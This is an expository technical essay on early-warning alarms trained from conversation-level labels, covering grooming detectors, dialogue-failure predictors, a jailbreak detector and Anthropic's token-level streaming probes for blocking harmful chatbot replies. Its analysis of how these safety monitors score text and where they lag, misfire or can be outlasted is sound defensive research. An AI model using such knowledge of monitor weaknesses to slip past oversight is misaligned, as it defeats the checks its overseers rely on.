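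Their detector has two stages. Each time a message arrives, a BERT language model classifies the latest 50 messages as grooming or not. A simple rule then raises the alarm once enough of the last ten classifications are positive. The researchers call this threshold "skepticism" and set it to five, so that one suspicious stretch would not trigger an alarm. A higher threshold makes alarms more precise but later, and the detector misses more predators.

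To measure timing, they use a penalty that grows with the number of messages l exchanged before the alarm:

penalty(l) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−p(l − 1))).

An alarm after the first message has a penalty of 0, and the penalty approaches 1 as the alarm gets later. The constant p sets how fast the penalty grows. Speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats the system catches. Latency-weighted F1 is speed multiplied by F1. Vogt and colleagues chose p so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at message 90, by which point a typical grooming chat contains about 20 messages that annotators labelled as grooming.

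Vogt and colleagues' best system had an F1 of 0.89, and its median alarm came at message 18, in chats with a median length of 1,055 messages. The two figures come from different tests. F1 was measured on short segments and timing on complete grooming chats, because no complete ordinary chats were available. The timing score also doesn't depend on whether anything suspicious had happened by message 18. The researchers chose not to require labels for single messages because they considered the first grooming message in a chat "highly subjective".

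### The charge of jumping to conclusions

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu et al., 2025) argues that detectors trained on chat-level labels "jump to conclusions". Risky messages are sparse, so many segments of a grooming chat contain mostly ordinary talk. If those segments are labeled "grooming", the classifier learns to treat ordinary talk as a warning sign. It then raises alarms too early in grooming chats and false alarms in normal ones.

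Vogt and colleagues had found an example in their own results, where one of their models raised alarms on excerpts that they thought could just as well have come from a chat between lovers. Affectionate talk is common in the grooming chats and probably very rare in the ordinary segments, so a model can learn to treat it as a sign of grooming, even though it doesn't separate the two in reality.

To fix this, An and colleagues label individual turns. They draw on luring communication theory, a 2007 account of how predators proceed, and on an earlier team's annotations of 155 of the grooming chats. The annotations distinguish the exchange of personal information, grooming in a narrower sense (which includes introducing sexual topics), and the approach, in which the predator seeks physical contact. An and colleagues label turns in the last two categories as risky and all other turns as harmless,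 including every turn in a normal chat. They treat exchanges of personal information as harmless because these also occur in normal chats.

They first train a language model, RoBERTa, to predict each turn's label from that turn and up to 50 earlier ones. They then freeze most of the model and retrain its final layers by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries decisions and adjusts to the resulting rewards. At each turn, the system can continue or raise an alarm, which ends the chat. They call the result SCoRL, for speed control reinforcement learning, and use the following rewards.

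| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Alarm on a risky turn | + speed |
| Alarm on any other turn | − speed |
| No alarm by the end of a normal chat | +1 |
| No alarm by the end of a grooming chat | −1 |

Here speed is 1 minus the penalty at the turn of the alarm. In each grooming chat, speed falls to 0.5 when 20 risky turns have accumulated. Suppose that happens at message 90. An alarm at message 30 then receives a reward of 0.82 if the annotators labelled that message risky. If they labelled message 31 harmless, an alarm there receives −0.82. The reward therefore depends heavily on exactly which messages are labelled risky, although the two alarms would protect a child about equally well.

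Weighting the reward by speed improved the results. A version that earned a constant +1 for a correct alarm and −1 for a wrong one was faster, but its precision was only 0.158, compared with 0.475 for SCoRL.

### What the turn labels improved

The test set has 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones. An and colleagues score each system with an older chat-level measure, which counts any alarm in a grooming chat as a success, and their own turn-level measure, which requires the alarm to fall on a risky turn. The counts in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report. The two RoBERTa rows show the model before reinforcement learning, trained either on the turn labels or on the chat's label copied to each turn.

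| System | Normal chats flagged | Grooming chats flagged | Alarms on a risky turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogt and colleagues' system | about 250 | 69 | 15 |
| RoBERTa, copied labels | about 7,000 | 69 | fewer than 10 |
| RoBERTa, turn labels | 40 | 69 | 22 |
| SCoRL, turn labels | 56 | 68 | 59 |

The two RoBERTa rows are the best evidence for the charge. With copied labels, the model flagged about 60% of normal chats, and it usually flagged grooming chats near the beginning. With turn labels, it flagged 0.3% of normal chats and still caught every predator. This result doesn't depend on the turn labels being correct, because the first two columns of counts are scored using only each chat's own label.

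However, the comparison exaggerates how poorly copied labels work. This model raises an alarm at the first positive turn, so one mistake is enough to flag a normal chat. Vogt and colleagues' system also learned from copied labels, but it waits for several positive windows and flagged only about 2% of normal chats. It had flagged a similar share in their own test, which used segments. Its F1 fell from 0.89 in that test to 0.36 on An and colleagues' chat-level measure, mainly because the new test has 69 grooming chats, compared with 1,426 grooming segments in the original. The number of false alarms was similar, but they outweighed the far smaller number of correct alarms.

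Reinforcement learning raised the number of alarms on risky turns from 22 to 59, but it also added 16 false alarms in normal chats, and the resulting model, SCoRL, missed one predator. SCoRL has a higher latency-weighted F1 than the model before this step on the turn-level measure (0.365 against 0.211) but a lower one on the chat-level measure (0.401 against 0.489). Most of the improvement in telling grooming from normal chats therefore came from training on turn labels, and reinforcement learning improved only the agreement between alarms and labels.

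A platform should also expect higher false-alarm rates than those in the test. The normal chats in the test average 36 turns and the grooming chats 2,050, so a normal chat offers far fewer chances for a false alarm. If false alarms were equally likely at every turn, the RoBERTa model with turn labels would flag about 18% of normal chats with 2,050 turns, SCoRL 24% and Vogt and colleagues' system about 70%. Real false alarms probably cluster in certain chats, which would make these figures too high, but checking this would require complete normal chats.

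### Better localization or agreement with the labels?

SCoRL raised its alarm on a risky turn in 59 of the grooming chats (86%), compared with 15 for the older system. SCoRL was trained on labels from the same annotation scheme that the test uses, and the older system was not, so some of the apparent gain in localization must come from learning what this scheme counts as risky. A fairer test would use labels from a second group of annotators with a different scheme, or evidence that the flagged turns contributed to the harm.

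Preuß and colleagues label requests for a phone number or an address as telling lines, whereas An and colleagues treat the exchange of personal information as harmless. An and colleagues' choice reduces false alarms, since ordinary people exchange such details too. But it would work poorly for finding offending turns in the removal sense, because a predator may be unable to arrange a meeting without that information. Their labels come closest to the rule-breaking sense, because they classify a turn by its content rather than its effect on later events.

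The theory behind the labels is also disputed. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites an analysis of 24 chat logs that found a network of overlapping strategies rather than a sequence of stages. In that analysis, exchanging personal information belongs to the central phase of entrapment, as part of building false trust. This finding makes it harder to believe that each chat has one optimal moment for an alarm, but it doesn't invalidate the turn labels, since an annotator can recognize an approach wherever it occurs. An and colleagues acknowledge that strategies can shift fluidly and that 77 labelled training chats cannot capture every variation.

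Their turn-level measure also combines two different errors. An alarm may come before anything risky has happened, or it may fall on a harmless message just after several risky ones. Only the first is jumping to a conclusion. Vogt and colleagues' system is especially likely to make the second error because it classifies windows of 50 messages and then waits for several positive results, so the message that completes the count need not be suspicious.

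The speed scores suggest that this matters. The older system's speed was 0.688, and a speed of 0.5 corresponds to the point by which 20 risky turns have typically accumulated. By the penalty formula, its median alarm came about three fifths of the way to that point, so several risky turns had probably occurred before the alarm, unless they were bunched at the end of that stretch. An and colleagues report that nearly half of the system's alarms fell on turns outside the theory's categories and 29% on exchanges of personal information, but these figures don't show how many alarms came before the first risky turn. Their evidence for premature alarms is therefore stronger in normal chats, where no turn justifies an alarm, than in grooming chats.

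### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Raising an alarm can be the right decision even when no risky turn prompted it. Vogt and colleagues write that a system must avoid misses by all means, because a miss could lead to a sexual assault. Peersman and colleagues likewise object to PAN's emphasis on precision in finding predators. They prefer a system that keeps nearly all predators on a list short enough for people to check.

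Suppose a platform considers one missed predator as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If it had to choose between raising an alarm now and never raising one, it should raise the alarm whenever the chance of grooming exceeded 1 in 1,001. In some settings, a few messages of ordinary talk between strangers might be enough to reach that level. A detector trained to wait for a risky turn would be too slow for this platform, even if it located such turns accurately.

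In a running chat, though, the platform can also wait for more messages. The only downside is the harm that may occur in the meantime, and waiting can prevent many false accusations. If the 20th risky turn comes at message 90, the speed scores imply a median alarm at about message 53 for Vogt and colleagues' system, 64 for RoBERTa with turn labels and 76 for SCoRL. The first two systems flagged all 69 predators, so switching from Vogt and colleagues' system to RoBERTa would mean waiting about 11 more messages but raising roughly 210 fewer false alarms. That seems worthwhile if the main danger is a meeting weeks later. It is less clearly so if the messages themselves harm the child, since some of those 11 may be harmful.

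SCoRL raised alarms later than the RoBERTa model it started from, flagged more normal chats and missed one predator. With only 69 grooming chats, the one miss could be chance, but these results give a platform that cares most about misses no reason to prefer SCoRL.

The right moment to raise an alarm also depends on what happens next. False alarms can do serious damage. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a father who was investigated after sending pictures of his toddler to a pediatrician. Vogt and colleagues suggest that where a platform can read the chats, trained reviewers should check each alarm before anyone blocks a user or calls the police. Where encryption prevents this, the software would have to run on the child's phone and alert the child or the parents, who lack that training.

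At the error rates in An and colleagues' test, if one chat in 10,000 involved grooming, the RoBERTa model with turn labels would raise about 34 false alarms for each predator it caught, and the older system about 215. Reviewers could plausibly read 35 chats to find one predator, but sending the same alarms straight to parents would cast suspicion on about 34 innocent people for each one found.

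## Failed dialogues: learning turn weights from the final outcome

In the grooming experiments, the largest improvement over copied labels came from people marking individual turns, which is slow and expensive. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, tried to improve on copied labels without turn labels by training a turn-by-turn alarm using only each conversation's final outcome. These outcomes are task failures, such as a customer's problem staying unsolved or an AI agent not finishing its task, rather than safety violations.

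Part of this carries over to safety monitoring, since there too each transcript has one label and the alarm has to come before the conversation ends. But people and agents can often rescue a failing task. An agent that uses the wrong password can try another, whereas nobody can take back the fraudulent email in the hospital conversation once the user has it. A task can also fail because something never happened, such as a booking that nobody confirmed, so a failed conversation may contain no bad turn. Failures also make up 33% to 60% of the conversations in these data, while harmful conversations are rare on most platforms.

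### From one outcome to a live alarm

Baidya and colleagues use an unmodified, ready-made language model to convert each turn, along with up to 20 recent turns of context, into a list of 1,024 numbers. They then train small networks to make predictions from these lists, using only the final outcomes as labels.

The first of these, the copied-label predictor, trains on conversation prefixes, each labeled with the whole conversation's outcome, and gives a failure score after each turn. Baidya and colleagues, like An and colleagues, object that copying the label this way teaches a model to treat ordinary turns as warning signs.

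For a forecast, however, copied labels teach the predictor to score an opening correctly, by how often conversations that start that way later fail. The score misleads only if someone reads it as a sign that something has already gone wrong. The objection to copying here is therefore that a small network may learn poorly from so many uninformative prefixes.

The MIL model is meant to find the turns that matter. For each turn k, one network computes a risk sₖ between 0 and 1, and another supplies an attention weight wₖ. The model then adds up the weighted risks:

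r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Training compares r with the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. This is conjunctive pooling, which did best on single instances in Jang and Kwon's experiment with digits. But each "turn" here includes its recent context, so a high risk doesn't necessarily come from the latest message.

The weights depend on every turn in the conversation, so they can't be computed until it ends. Baidya and colleagues train a weight estimator to predict a turn's final weight from the turn and its context. If the weights were instead computed over only the turns so far, the first message would always have a weight of 1.

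The system multiplies each turn's estimated weight by the turn's risk to get its contribution, and keeps the ten largest contributions so far as evidence. A fusion network combines these with the copied-label score and the elapsed time into a probability of failure. An alarm can go off when this probability passes a threshold, or a separate stopping policy can decide when to raise it.

### Which turn does the model blame?

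Suppose a conversation has three turns with risks of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Its score is 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.55. The last column of the table shows what the score would be without each turn, if the other risks stayed the same and the remaining weights were rescaled to sum to 1.

| Turn | Risk | Weight | Contribution | Score without this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
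| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The third turn contributes most to the score, but the second has the highest risk, so the turn a moderator blames depends on which number they use. Judged by how removing a turn changes the score, the second turn is to blame. Removing the third would raise the score, because its risk is below the weighted average.

Training corrects a turn's risk in proportion to the turn's weight, so the risk of a turn with almost no weight may be arbitrary. A high weight may belong to a reassuring turn, such as "Thanks, that fixed it", which keeps the score of a successful conversation low. Contributions are safer than weights for raising alarms, because they can all be close to zero in a successful conversation, while the weights must sum to 1. But a large contribution shows only how the model computed its score, not that the turn caused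 the failure.

### How much of a failed conversation points to failure

To see where evidence of failure appears, Baidya and colleagues asked three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) to rate every turn in 100 failed conversations from each dataset, from 1 (no contribution to the failure) to 5 (a decisive contribution). In the table, highly rated turns are those with an average rating of at least 4, and the last column shows how far through the conversation the first such turn came on average.

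| Dataset | Conversations | Failed | Median turns | Highly rated turns | First highly rated turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 24,128 | 50% | 53 | 4.7% | 73% |
| BETOLD (appointment booking) | 13,524 | 33% | 23 | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuasion for Good (charity appeals) | 1,017 | 46% | 21 | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld (agents using apps) | 4,725 | 60% | 26 | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 11,481 | 33% | 44 | 9.5% | 69% |

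Highly rated turns are therefore few and tend to come late. The figures depend on how one combines the ratings. If a turn counts as highly rated when at least two of the three models rate it 4 or 5, the share of such turns rises to between 7.5% and 15.7%, and the first one comes 56% to 75% of the way through the dialogue.

As a check, one of the researchers rated every turn in 50 of the failed conversations, ten from each dataset, without seeing the models' ratings. The human and model rankings of turns had correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. In the same AppWorld conversations, the researcher rated 20% of turns highly and the models rated 12% highly. The check supports the general pattern better than the rating of any particular turn.

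The models also read each full conversation before rating its turns, so they may have given high ratings to turns that merely reveal a failure. In one of the charity appeals, the persuader claims in turn 11 that the two of them almost have a moral obligation to give two dollars each. The other person objects in turn 12 and declines to give anything in turn 18. The refusal is the clearest sign that the appeal failed, but the earlier pressure may have caused the failure. Likewise, in the hospital conversation, message 7 reveals the failure, but the harm occurs earlier, in message 4.

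### What the evidence added to the alarm

Baidya and colleagues compared the predictors using the same rule, which raises an alarm once the score passes a threshold and never withdraws it. A prediction counts as correct if the conversation fails and sets off an alarm, or succeeds without one. The table gives each predictor's best accuracy over all thresholds, regardless of how late the alarms came.

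| Dataset | Copied labels | Fused model | MIL evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.890 |
| BETOLD | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Persuasion for Good | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.745 |
| AppWorld | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.793 |
| ALFWorld | 0.925 | 0.946 | 0.964 |

The fused model beat the copied-label predictor on every dataset, but the gains were large only on customer support and BETOLD. About two thirds of BETOLD's conversations succeed, so a system that never raised an alarm would score about 0.67, almost as high as the copied-label predictor. On Persuasion for Good, the gain amounts to three of the 102 test conversations.

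The MIL evidence alone had the highest accuracy on all five datasets, but its alarms came late. Baidya and colleagues use hypervolume to account for timing. A setting that is right 80% of the time and raises its alarms 60% of the way through the dialogue on average covers an area of 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. The hypervolume is the total area covered by all of a predictor's settings, with overlaps counted once. On BETOLD, it was 0.118 for the MIL evidence alone and 0.511 for the fused model, which also scored higher on the other four datasets. The fused model's hypervolume was 1% to 10% higher than the copied-label predictor's.

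A platform that reviews finished conversations would therefore do better with the MIL evidence alone, and one that needs time to intervene would do better with the fused model. The fused model is probably less accurate because it also uses the copied-label score, which rises early and is less reliable. Because an alarm cannot be withdrawn, one early overestimate is enough to misclassify a successful conversation.

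The improvement over copying may also come partly from memory. The copied-label predictor uses only the recent context, whereas the ten stored contributions can come from any earlier turn. This difference matters most in long conversations, such as the customer-support chats. Memory can't explain the whole improvement, because accuracy rose by 0.108 on the short BETOLD dialogues and by only 0.021 on the much longer ALFWorld ones. A fairer comparison would also give the copied-label predictor its ten highest earlier scores.

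### Setting the price of waiting

Waiting for another turn usually makes an alarm more accurate but leaves less time to act on it. Baidya and colleagues train a stopping policy, α-STOP, that lets the operator choose the balance with one number, α, between 0 and 1. During training, the policy receives a penalty of α for a wrong final decision and (1 − α)/T for each turn, where T is a fixed length that about 90% of the dataset's conversations don't exceed.

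If T is 50 and α is 0.8, each turn adds a penalty of 0.2/50 = 0.004, so waiting ten more turns adds 0.04. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong decision by more than 0.04/0.8, or 5 percentage points. With α at 0.5, the same wait adds 0.1 and has to lower that chance by more than 20 percentage points.

The policy first learns to imitate threshold rules tuned for eleven values of α. Reinforcement learning then refines it, using the evidence and the representation of the current turn as well as the fused probability. On customer support, its best accuracy was 0.874, compared with 0.813 for a threshold on the fused model. Higher values of α consistently led to later alarms on every dataset, so an operator can make alarms earlier or later by changing α, without training a new model.

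Prompted language models can achieve part of this performance without training on thousands of outcomes. Baidya and colleagues also gave the models ten example conversations and asked for the probability of failure after every turn. Gemini 3 Pro's best accuracy on customer support was 0.872, almost the same as α-STOP's, and it beat α-STOP on AppWorld and ALFWorld. But α-STOP had the higher hypervolume on all five datasets, and it uses much smaller networks.

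A safety team would have to change the penalties before using this policy. A missed failure and a false alarm carry the same penalty, which would not suit a platform looking for predators. The policy is also penalized for every turn of a successful conversation. With α at 0.4 and T at 50, the penalty for watching a successful 50-turn conversation to its end is 0.6, while the penalty for a false alarm at the first turn is about 0.41, so the policy does better by interrupting a conversation in which nothing is wrong. For safety monitoring, it would make more sense to penalize delay only in harmful conversations, where waiting allows more harm.

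*TRACER* (2026), another system for predicting failures in task dialogues, builds the preference for early warnings into the predictor itself. When the predictor scores a prefix of a failed dialogue above 0.5, training adds a reward that depends on how much of the dialogue remains. This encourages useful early warnings, but it also rewards overstating the risk at the start, where Baidya and colleagues' ratings suggest there is usually the least evidence. Baidya and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the forecast separate from the stopping policy, so the preference for early alarms doesn't affect the estimated risk.

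### Better alarms without proof of localization

Baidya and colleagues had both the ratings of single turns and a model that assigns a contribution to each turn, but they report no direct comparison. Their appendices show that the ten largest contributions account for more than 90% of the total in every dataset. They caution that this describes the model's representation, not the true importance of turns. Ten turns are also almost half of a typical charity appeal, so the result is weaker support for sparsity than it may seem. Another analysis shows that among prefixes with similar copied-label scores, those with more evidence usually fail more often. The evidence is therefore useful for forecasting, but this doesn't establish that it comes from the right turns.

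The timing of the alarms can't settle the question either. On BETOLD, the hypervolume implies that alarms based on the MIL evidence alone, at its most accurate setting, came at least 85% of the way through the conversation on average. The first highly rated turn came at 84%. These figures are consistent, but a model that always put its weight on the last few turns could produce the same match without identifying the turn that mattered in any particular conversation.

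In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might do this. They train models to find the first mistake in a maths solution, using only whether the final answer is correct. Each instance is a prefix of the solution. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so a model can fit every label by judging that prefix and ignoring the shorter ones. With maximum pooling, their model produced meaningful scores only for the last prefix. They warn that attention pooling can fail in the same way, by putting all its weight on that prefix.

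Baidya and colleagues' model carries a similar risk because it represents each turn together with its recent context. In a conversation of about 20 turns, the last turn's representation covers almost all of them, so a high weight on that turn may mean only that its representation best summarizes the conversation.

To counter this, Jia and colleagues derive the weights from the scores themselves:

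wₖ = exp(pₖ/c) / (exp(p₁/c) + … + exp(pₙ/c)),

where pₖ is the predicted probability that prefix k contains a mistake. The constant c controls how strongly the highest score dominates. With scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and c set to 1, the weights are about 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, and the pooled score is 0.62. The instance with the highest score now always has the largest weight and the largest contribution, which removes the ambiguity in the earlier example. Every instance also keeps some weight, so training continues to correct all of them.

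Unlike Baidya and colleagues, they tested localization directly, using solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. Their F1 score combines how often a model identifies the exact step in faulty solutions with how often it accepts correct ones. With the larger of two base models, their method averaged 40.2 out of 100 across four test sets, compared with 38.1 for the best competing method. They also trained on about 30,000 solutions labeled from human marks of the first error, so that each solution labeled faulty contained a mistake. With this data, a model trained using their pooling rule performed nearly as well as one trained on labels for every step.

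Outcome labels alone can therefore teach a model to locate mistakes, at least in maths, where the standard assumption holds almost exactly because once a step is wrong, every longer prefix contains the mistake. The hospital conversation is closer to the maths case than a customer-support chat is, because every prefix from message 4 onwards contains the fraudulent email. But performance depended on c, and Jia and colleagues chose its value using one of the test sets with marked mistakes. A developer with only conversation-level labels would not have such a test set.

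### A risk score that can only rise

*ParetoMIL*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes an alarm trained on dialogue-level labels in which each new turn can raise the risk score or leave it unchanged but never lower it. Like α-STOP, it uses a single trigger with an adjustable setting that balances accuracy against earliness.

A score that can only rise works well for detecting whether harm has already occurred, and an attacker can't lower it by adding harmless messages after a harmful one. It works less well for predicting whether a task will fail, because people and agents can recover. In one AppWorld conversation, an agent trying to send money receives four error messages in its first 20 turns, then logs in successfully in turn 22. That login is a good reason to lower the estimated risk, even though the agent ultimately fails.

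Because the score can't fall, a mistaken increase is permanent. Suppose a real security trainer asks for the payroll email and the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.7, which sets off an alarm with a threshold of 0.6. The score stays that high even if the trainer then asks for a banner saying that the message is part of an exercise. If a reviewer dismisses the alarm and lets the conversation continue, the score remains above the threshold for every later turn. The platform then has to reset the score or look for further increases, or it will receive either constant alarms or no more at all.

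How much this matters depends on the pooling rule and on what the alarm does. Using the highest turn score so far gives a score that never falls. If the first alarm ends the conversation, this changes nothing, because the highest score and the original score first pass the threshold at the same turn. But a rule such as Vogt and colleagues' waits for five positive results among the last ten. A single spike would keep the score high and trigger the alarm four turns later, so the rule would no longer protect against isolated mistakes. Noisy-OR never falls either, and it has the added drawback of rising with the length of a conversation.

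Baidya and colleagues' method similarly retains evidence, dropping a stored contribution only when ten larger ones replace it. The final probability can still fall when a conversation improves, because the fusion network also receives the copied-label score, which can drop.

### A strong detector with no training on turns

Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler built a jailbreak detector that reached an F1 of 0.939 on 14,038 test conversations, with a recall of 92.1% and a precision of 95.9%. It flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. The best competing system, Claude Opus 4.7, had an F1 of 0.869. The turn-level MIL loss had a weight of zero, so training did not directly encourage the detector to score individual turns correctly.

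The detector first encodes each turn separately, then uses attention to compare the turns and look up particular words. When Hu and colleagues replaced this second stage with an average of the turn representations, recall fell to 75.6% and false alarms rose to 4.6% of safe conversations. Attention across turns therefore helps the detector recognize jailbreaks, but it may do so through the conversation's overall pattern, without identifying an offending turn.

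Hu and colleagues also measured attention in 500 jailbreaks and 500 safe conversations, and found that later turns received more of it in jailbreaks. For the part of the network that looks up words, the average attention at turn 21 was about 16 times as high in jailbreaks as in safe conversations. They interpret this as a sign that the detector learned to examine late user messages, where attackers often make their harmful requests. These are averages by position, so they don't show whether attention fell on the offending turn in any given conversation. If jailbreaks in the sample tended to be longer, that could also explain part of the difference.

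The test set offers a way to check this, because 729 of its jailbreaks have a single adversarial turn at a random late position in an otherwise harmless conversation. Hu and colleagues don't report how often the detector's attention peaks at that turn. They could also run the detector on each successive prefix and record when its score first passes the threshold, which would test both localization and early warning. The harmless turns just before and after the inserted one would be the most informative, since a detector that only gave more weight to late user messages would often flag those instead.

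## Anthropic's streaming probes: one label for a whole exchange

A chatbot writes its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a monitor reacts only at the end of a turn, the user may already have read a harmful reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at Anthropic that gives a score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Its training data have only one label per exchange, covering both the user's input and the assistant's reply. In MIL terms, the exchange is the bag and each token is an instance, so a single label may have to apply to thousands of instances.

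Anthropic calls monitors of this kind constitutional classifiers, after the written rules it uses to generate their training data. Under one example rule in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's chatbot, Claude, should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The rules in Cunningham and colleagues' work concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

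The token scores come from a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's internal activations. At token t, the probe takes the activations from every layer as one long list ψₜ and computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b and pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ)),

where W and b are learned. The number zₜ is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a score pₜ of 0.5, and higher logits mean that harm is more likely. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

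### Why a harmless opening drifts towards 0.5

The simplest way to train the probe is label copying, which gives every token the label of its exchange. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. Suppose two users both send message 1 of the hospital conversation, saying that they run security training, and both receive the same offer of help. The first user then gets the fraudulent payroll email, and the second gets a slide deck on spotting such emails. The first exchange is labeled 1 and the second 0, so the tokens in their identical openings get opposite labels.

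Claude's activations at a token depend only on that token and the text before it. They are therefore identical in the two openings, and the probe must give each opening token the same score p in both exchanges. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. For the two exchanges together, the loss at an opening token is

−log p − log(1 − p),

and its slope is −1/p + 1/(1 − p). The slope is zero when p = 1 − p, so the best possible score is 0.5. More generally, if a exchanges with this opening turn harmful and b do not, the best score is a/(a + b).

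This score is a correct forecast for the training data, like the early scores of Baidya and colleagues' copied-label predictor. But Anthropic's monitor is used to decide whether to interrupt the reply now, and nothing in the opening justifies that. The forecast also depends on how the developer assembled the data. If 95 of every 100 training exchanges with this opening turn harmful, the score is 0.95, even if hardly any real security trainers go on to commit fraud.

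### Averaging over 16 tokens

One of Cunningham and colleagues' two remedies is to average the logits of the latest 16 tokens before computing the loss:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Averaging the logits stops one odd token from getting an exchange flagged. Suppose a token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have logits of −3. Alone, the odd token would score above 0.999. The averaged logit is (10 − 45)/16, or about −2.2, which gives a score of 0.10. The evidence has to persist over several tokens to produce a high score.

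Training ignores the first 15 positions, where there is no full window, unless the exchange is shorter than that. In use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which updates a single running number at each token and weights recent tokens most. Cunningham and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to store, and did not try it during training.

Averaging makes the score less precise about where harmful text is. The score at the start of a harmful passage still includes tokens from the harmless text before it, and the score just after the passage includes tokens from inside it. A lag of a few words matters little when identifying which long reply was harmful, but it can make the monitor flag the next turn instead if that turn is short.

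### Weighting the loss towards the highest scores

Averaging alone doesn't solve the problem of the shared opening, because a long harmless opening still gets the wrong label at every token. The other remedy changes how much each position counts in the loss:

L = w₁₆ℓ₁₆ + w₁₇ℓ₁₇ + … + wₙℓₙ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (exp(z̄₁₆/τ) + … + exp(z̄ₙ/τ)).

Here ℓₜ is the cross-entropy at position t, computed from the averaged logit and the label of the exchange. The weights come from a softmax, which turns numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, with larger numbers getting larger shares. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. As τ approaches 0, the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring position, and as τ grows, the weights approach equality. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

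Suppose a harmful exchange has three scored positions, two in the opening and one in the harmful part, with averaged logits of −2, −2 and 3. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135 and exp(3) about 20.09, the last position's softmax weight is 20.09/(0.135 + 0.135 + 20.09), or about 99%. The opening's wrong labels therefore have little effect on the loss, which is 0.08. With equal weights it would be 1.43, mostly from the opening.

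The table shows how strongly training pushes each logit upwards. If we treat the weights as fixed, the push is the label minus the score, multiplied by the position's weight.

| Position | Averaged logit | Score | Softmax weight | Push, equal weights | Push, softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −2 | 0.12 | 0.7% | 0.294 | 0.006 |
| Opening | −2 | 0.12 | 0.7% | 0.294 | 0.006 |
| Harmful part | 3 | 0.95 | 98.7% | 0.016 | 0.047 |

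With equal weights, training mostly raises the score of harmless text. Suppose all three logits are −2 in the harmless exchange with the same opening. Each opening token then gets a downward push of 0.04 under either method. With equal weights, the upward push of 0.294 is larger, so the opening's score rises towards 0.5. The score stays low with softmax weights because the downward push is larger than the upward one.

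The same weights also increase the penalty for confident false alarms. If the three logits of −2, −2 and 3 occur in a harmless exchange, the last position still takes 99% of the weight, but its score of 0.95 is now wrong. The loss is 3.01, compared with 1.10 under equal weights, and training pushes the false alarm down about three times as hard. Cunningham and colleagues want this heavy penalty because in live use a single flag blocks the rest of the reply, however well the probe scored everything else. They reject weighting by the size of the logit regardless of sign because that would also penalize a confident "harmless" score early in a harmful exchange.

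The 99% figure depends on the exchange being short. If 10,000 harmless tokens have logits of −2 and one harmful token has a logit of 3, the harmful token gets only 1.5% of the weight. A passage of 200 such harmful tokens would get about 75%. The probe can still raise the passage's share above 99% by lowering the harmless logits to −6.

Jia and colleagues' pooling rule for maths solutions uses the same kind of weights to combine the scores into one prediction. Cunningham and colleagues compare the score at every position with the label and weight the resulting errors, so the probe still produces a series of scores that the system can use while Claude is writing. Many other probes, including some in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), pool the token scores into a single score per prompt.

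### What decides where the blame settles

If all n scored positions have the same logit z, as they may at the start of training, each weight is exp(z)/(n · exp(z)), or 1/n. Every token in a harmful exchange is then weighted equally, as in label copying. The softmax can only amplify existing differences between logits, so the first differences must come from something else.

In the two hospital exchanges, that something is the contrast between the labels. When all logits are 0 and the exchanges are equally long, each opening token is pushed up by 0.5/n in the harmful exchange and down by 0.5/n in the harmless one, so the two pushes cancel. The fraudulent email appears only in the harmful exchange, so its tokens are only pushed up, while the slide deck's tokens are only pushed down. Once the email's logits have risen, its tokens take most of the weight in the harmful exchange, and the opening's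 score can fall.

Real exchanges rarely come in such pairs, and all tokens share the same W. If W starts at zero and the data contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless exchanges, the first update moves W towards the difference between the average activations in the two groups. Anything more common in harmful exchanges therefore tends to score higher early in training, whether or not it is harmful. With a temperature of 1, the upward push on a position in a harmful exchange is proportional to its current score, so these early differences tend to grow.

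Harmless exchanges can correct a score that is mistakenly high. If the claim to run security training has gained a high score and then appears in a harmless exchange, it takes most of the weight there, and training lowers its score sharply. The weighted loss therefore makes each hard negative like this one more effective, but it can't correct the score if the training data contains no such exchange.

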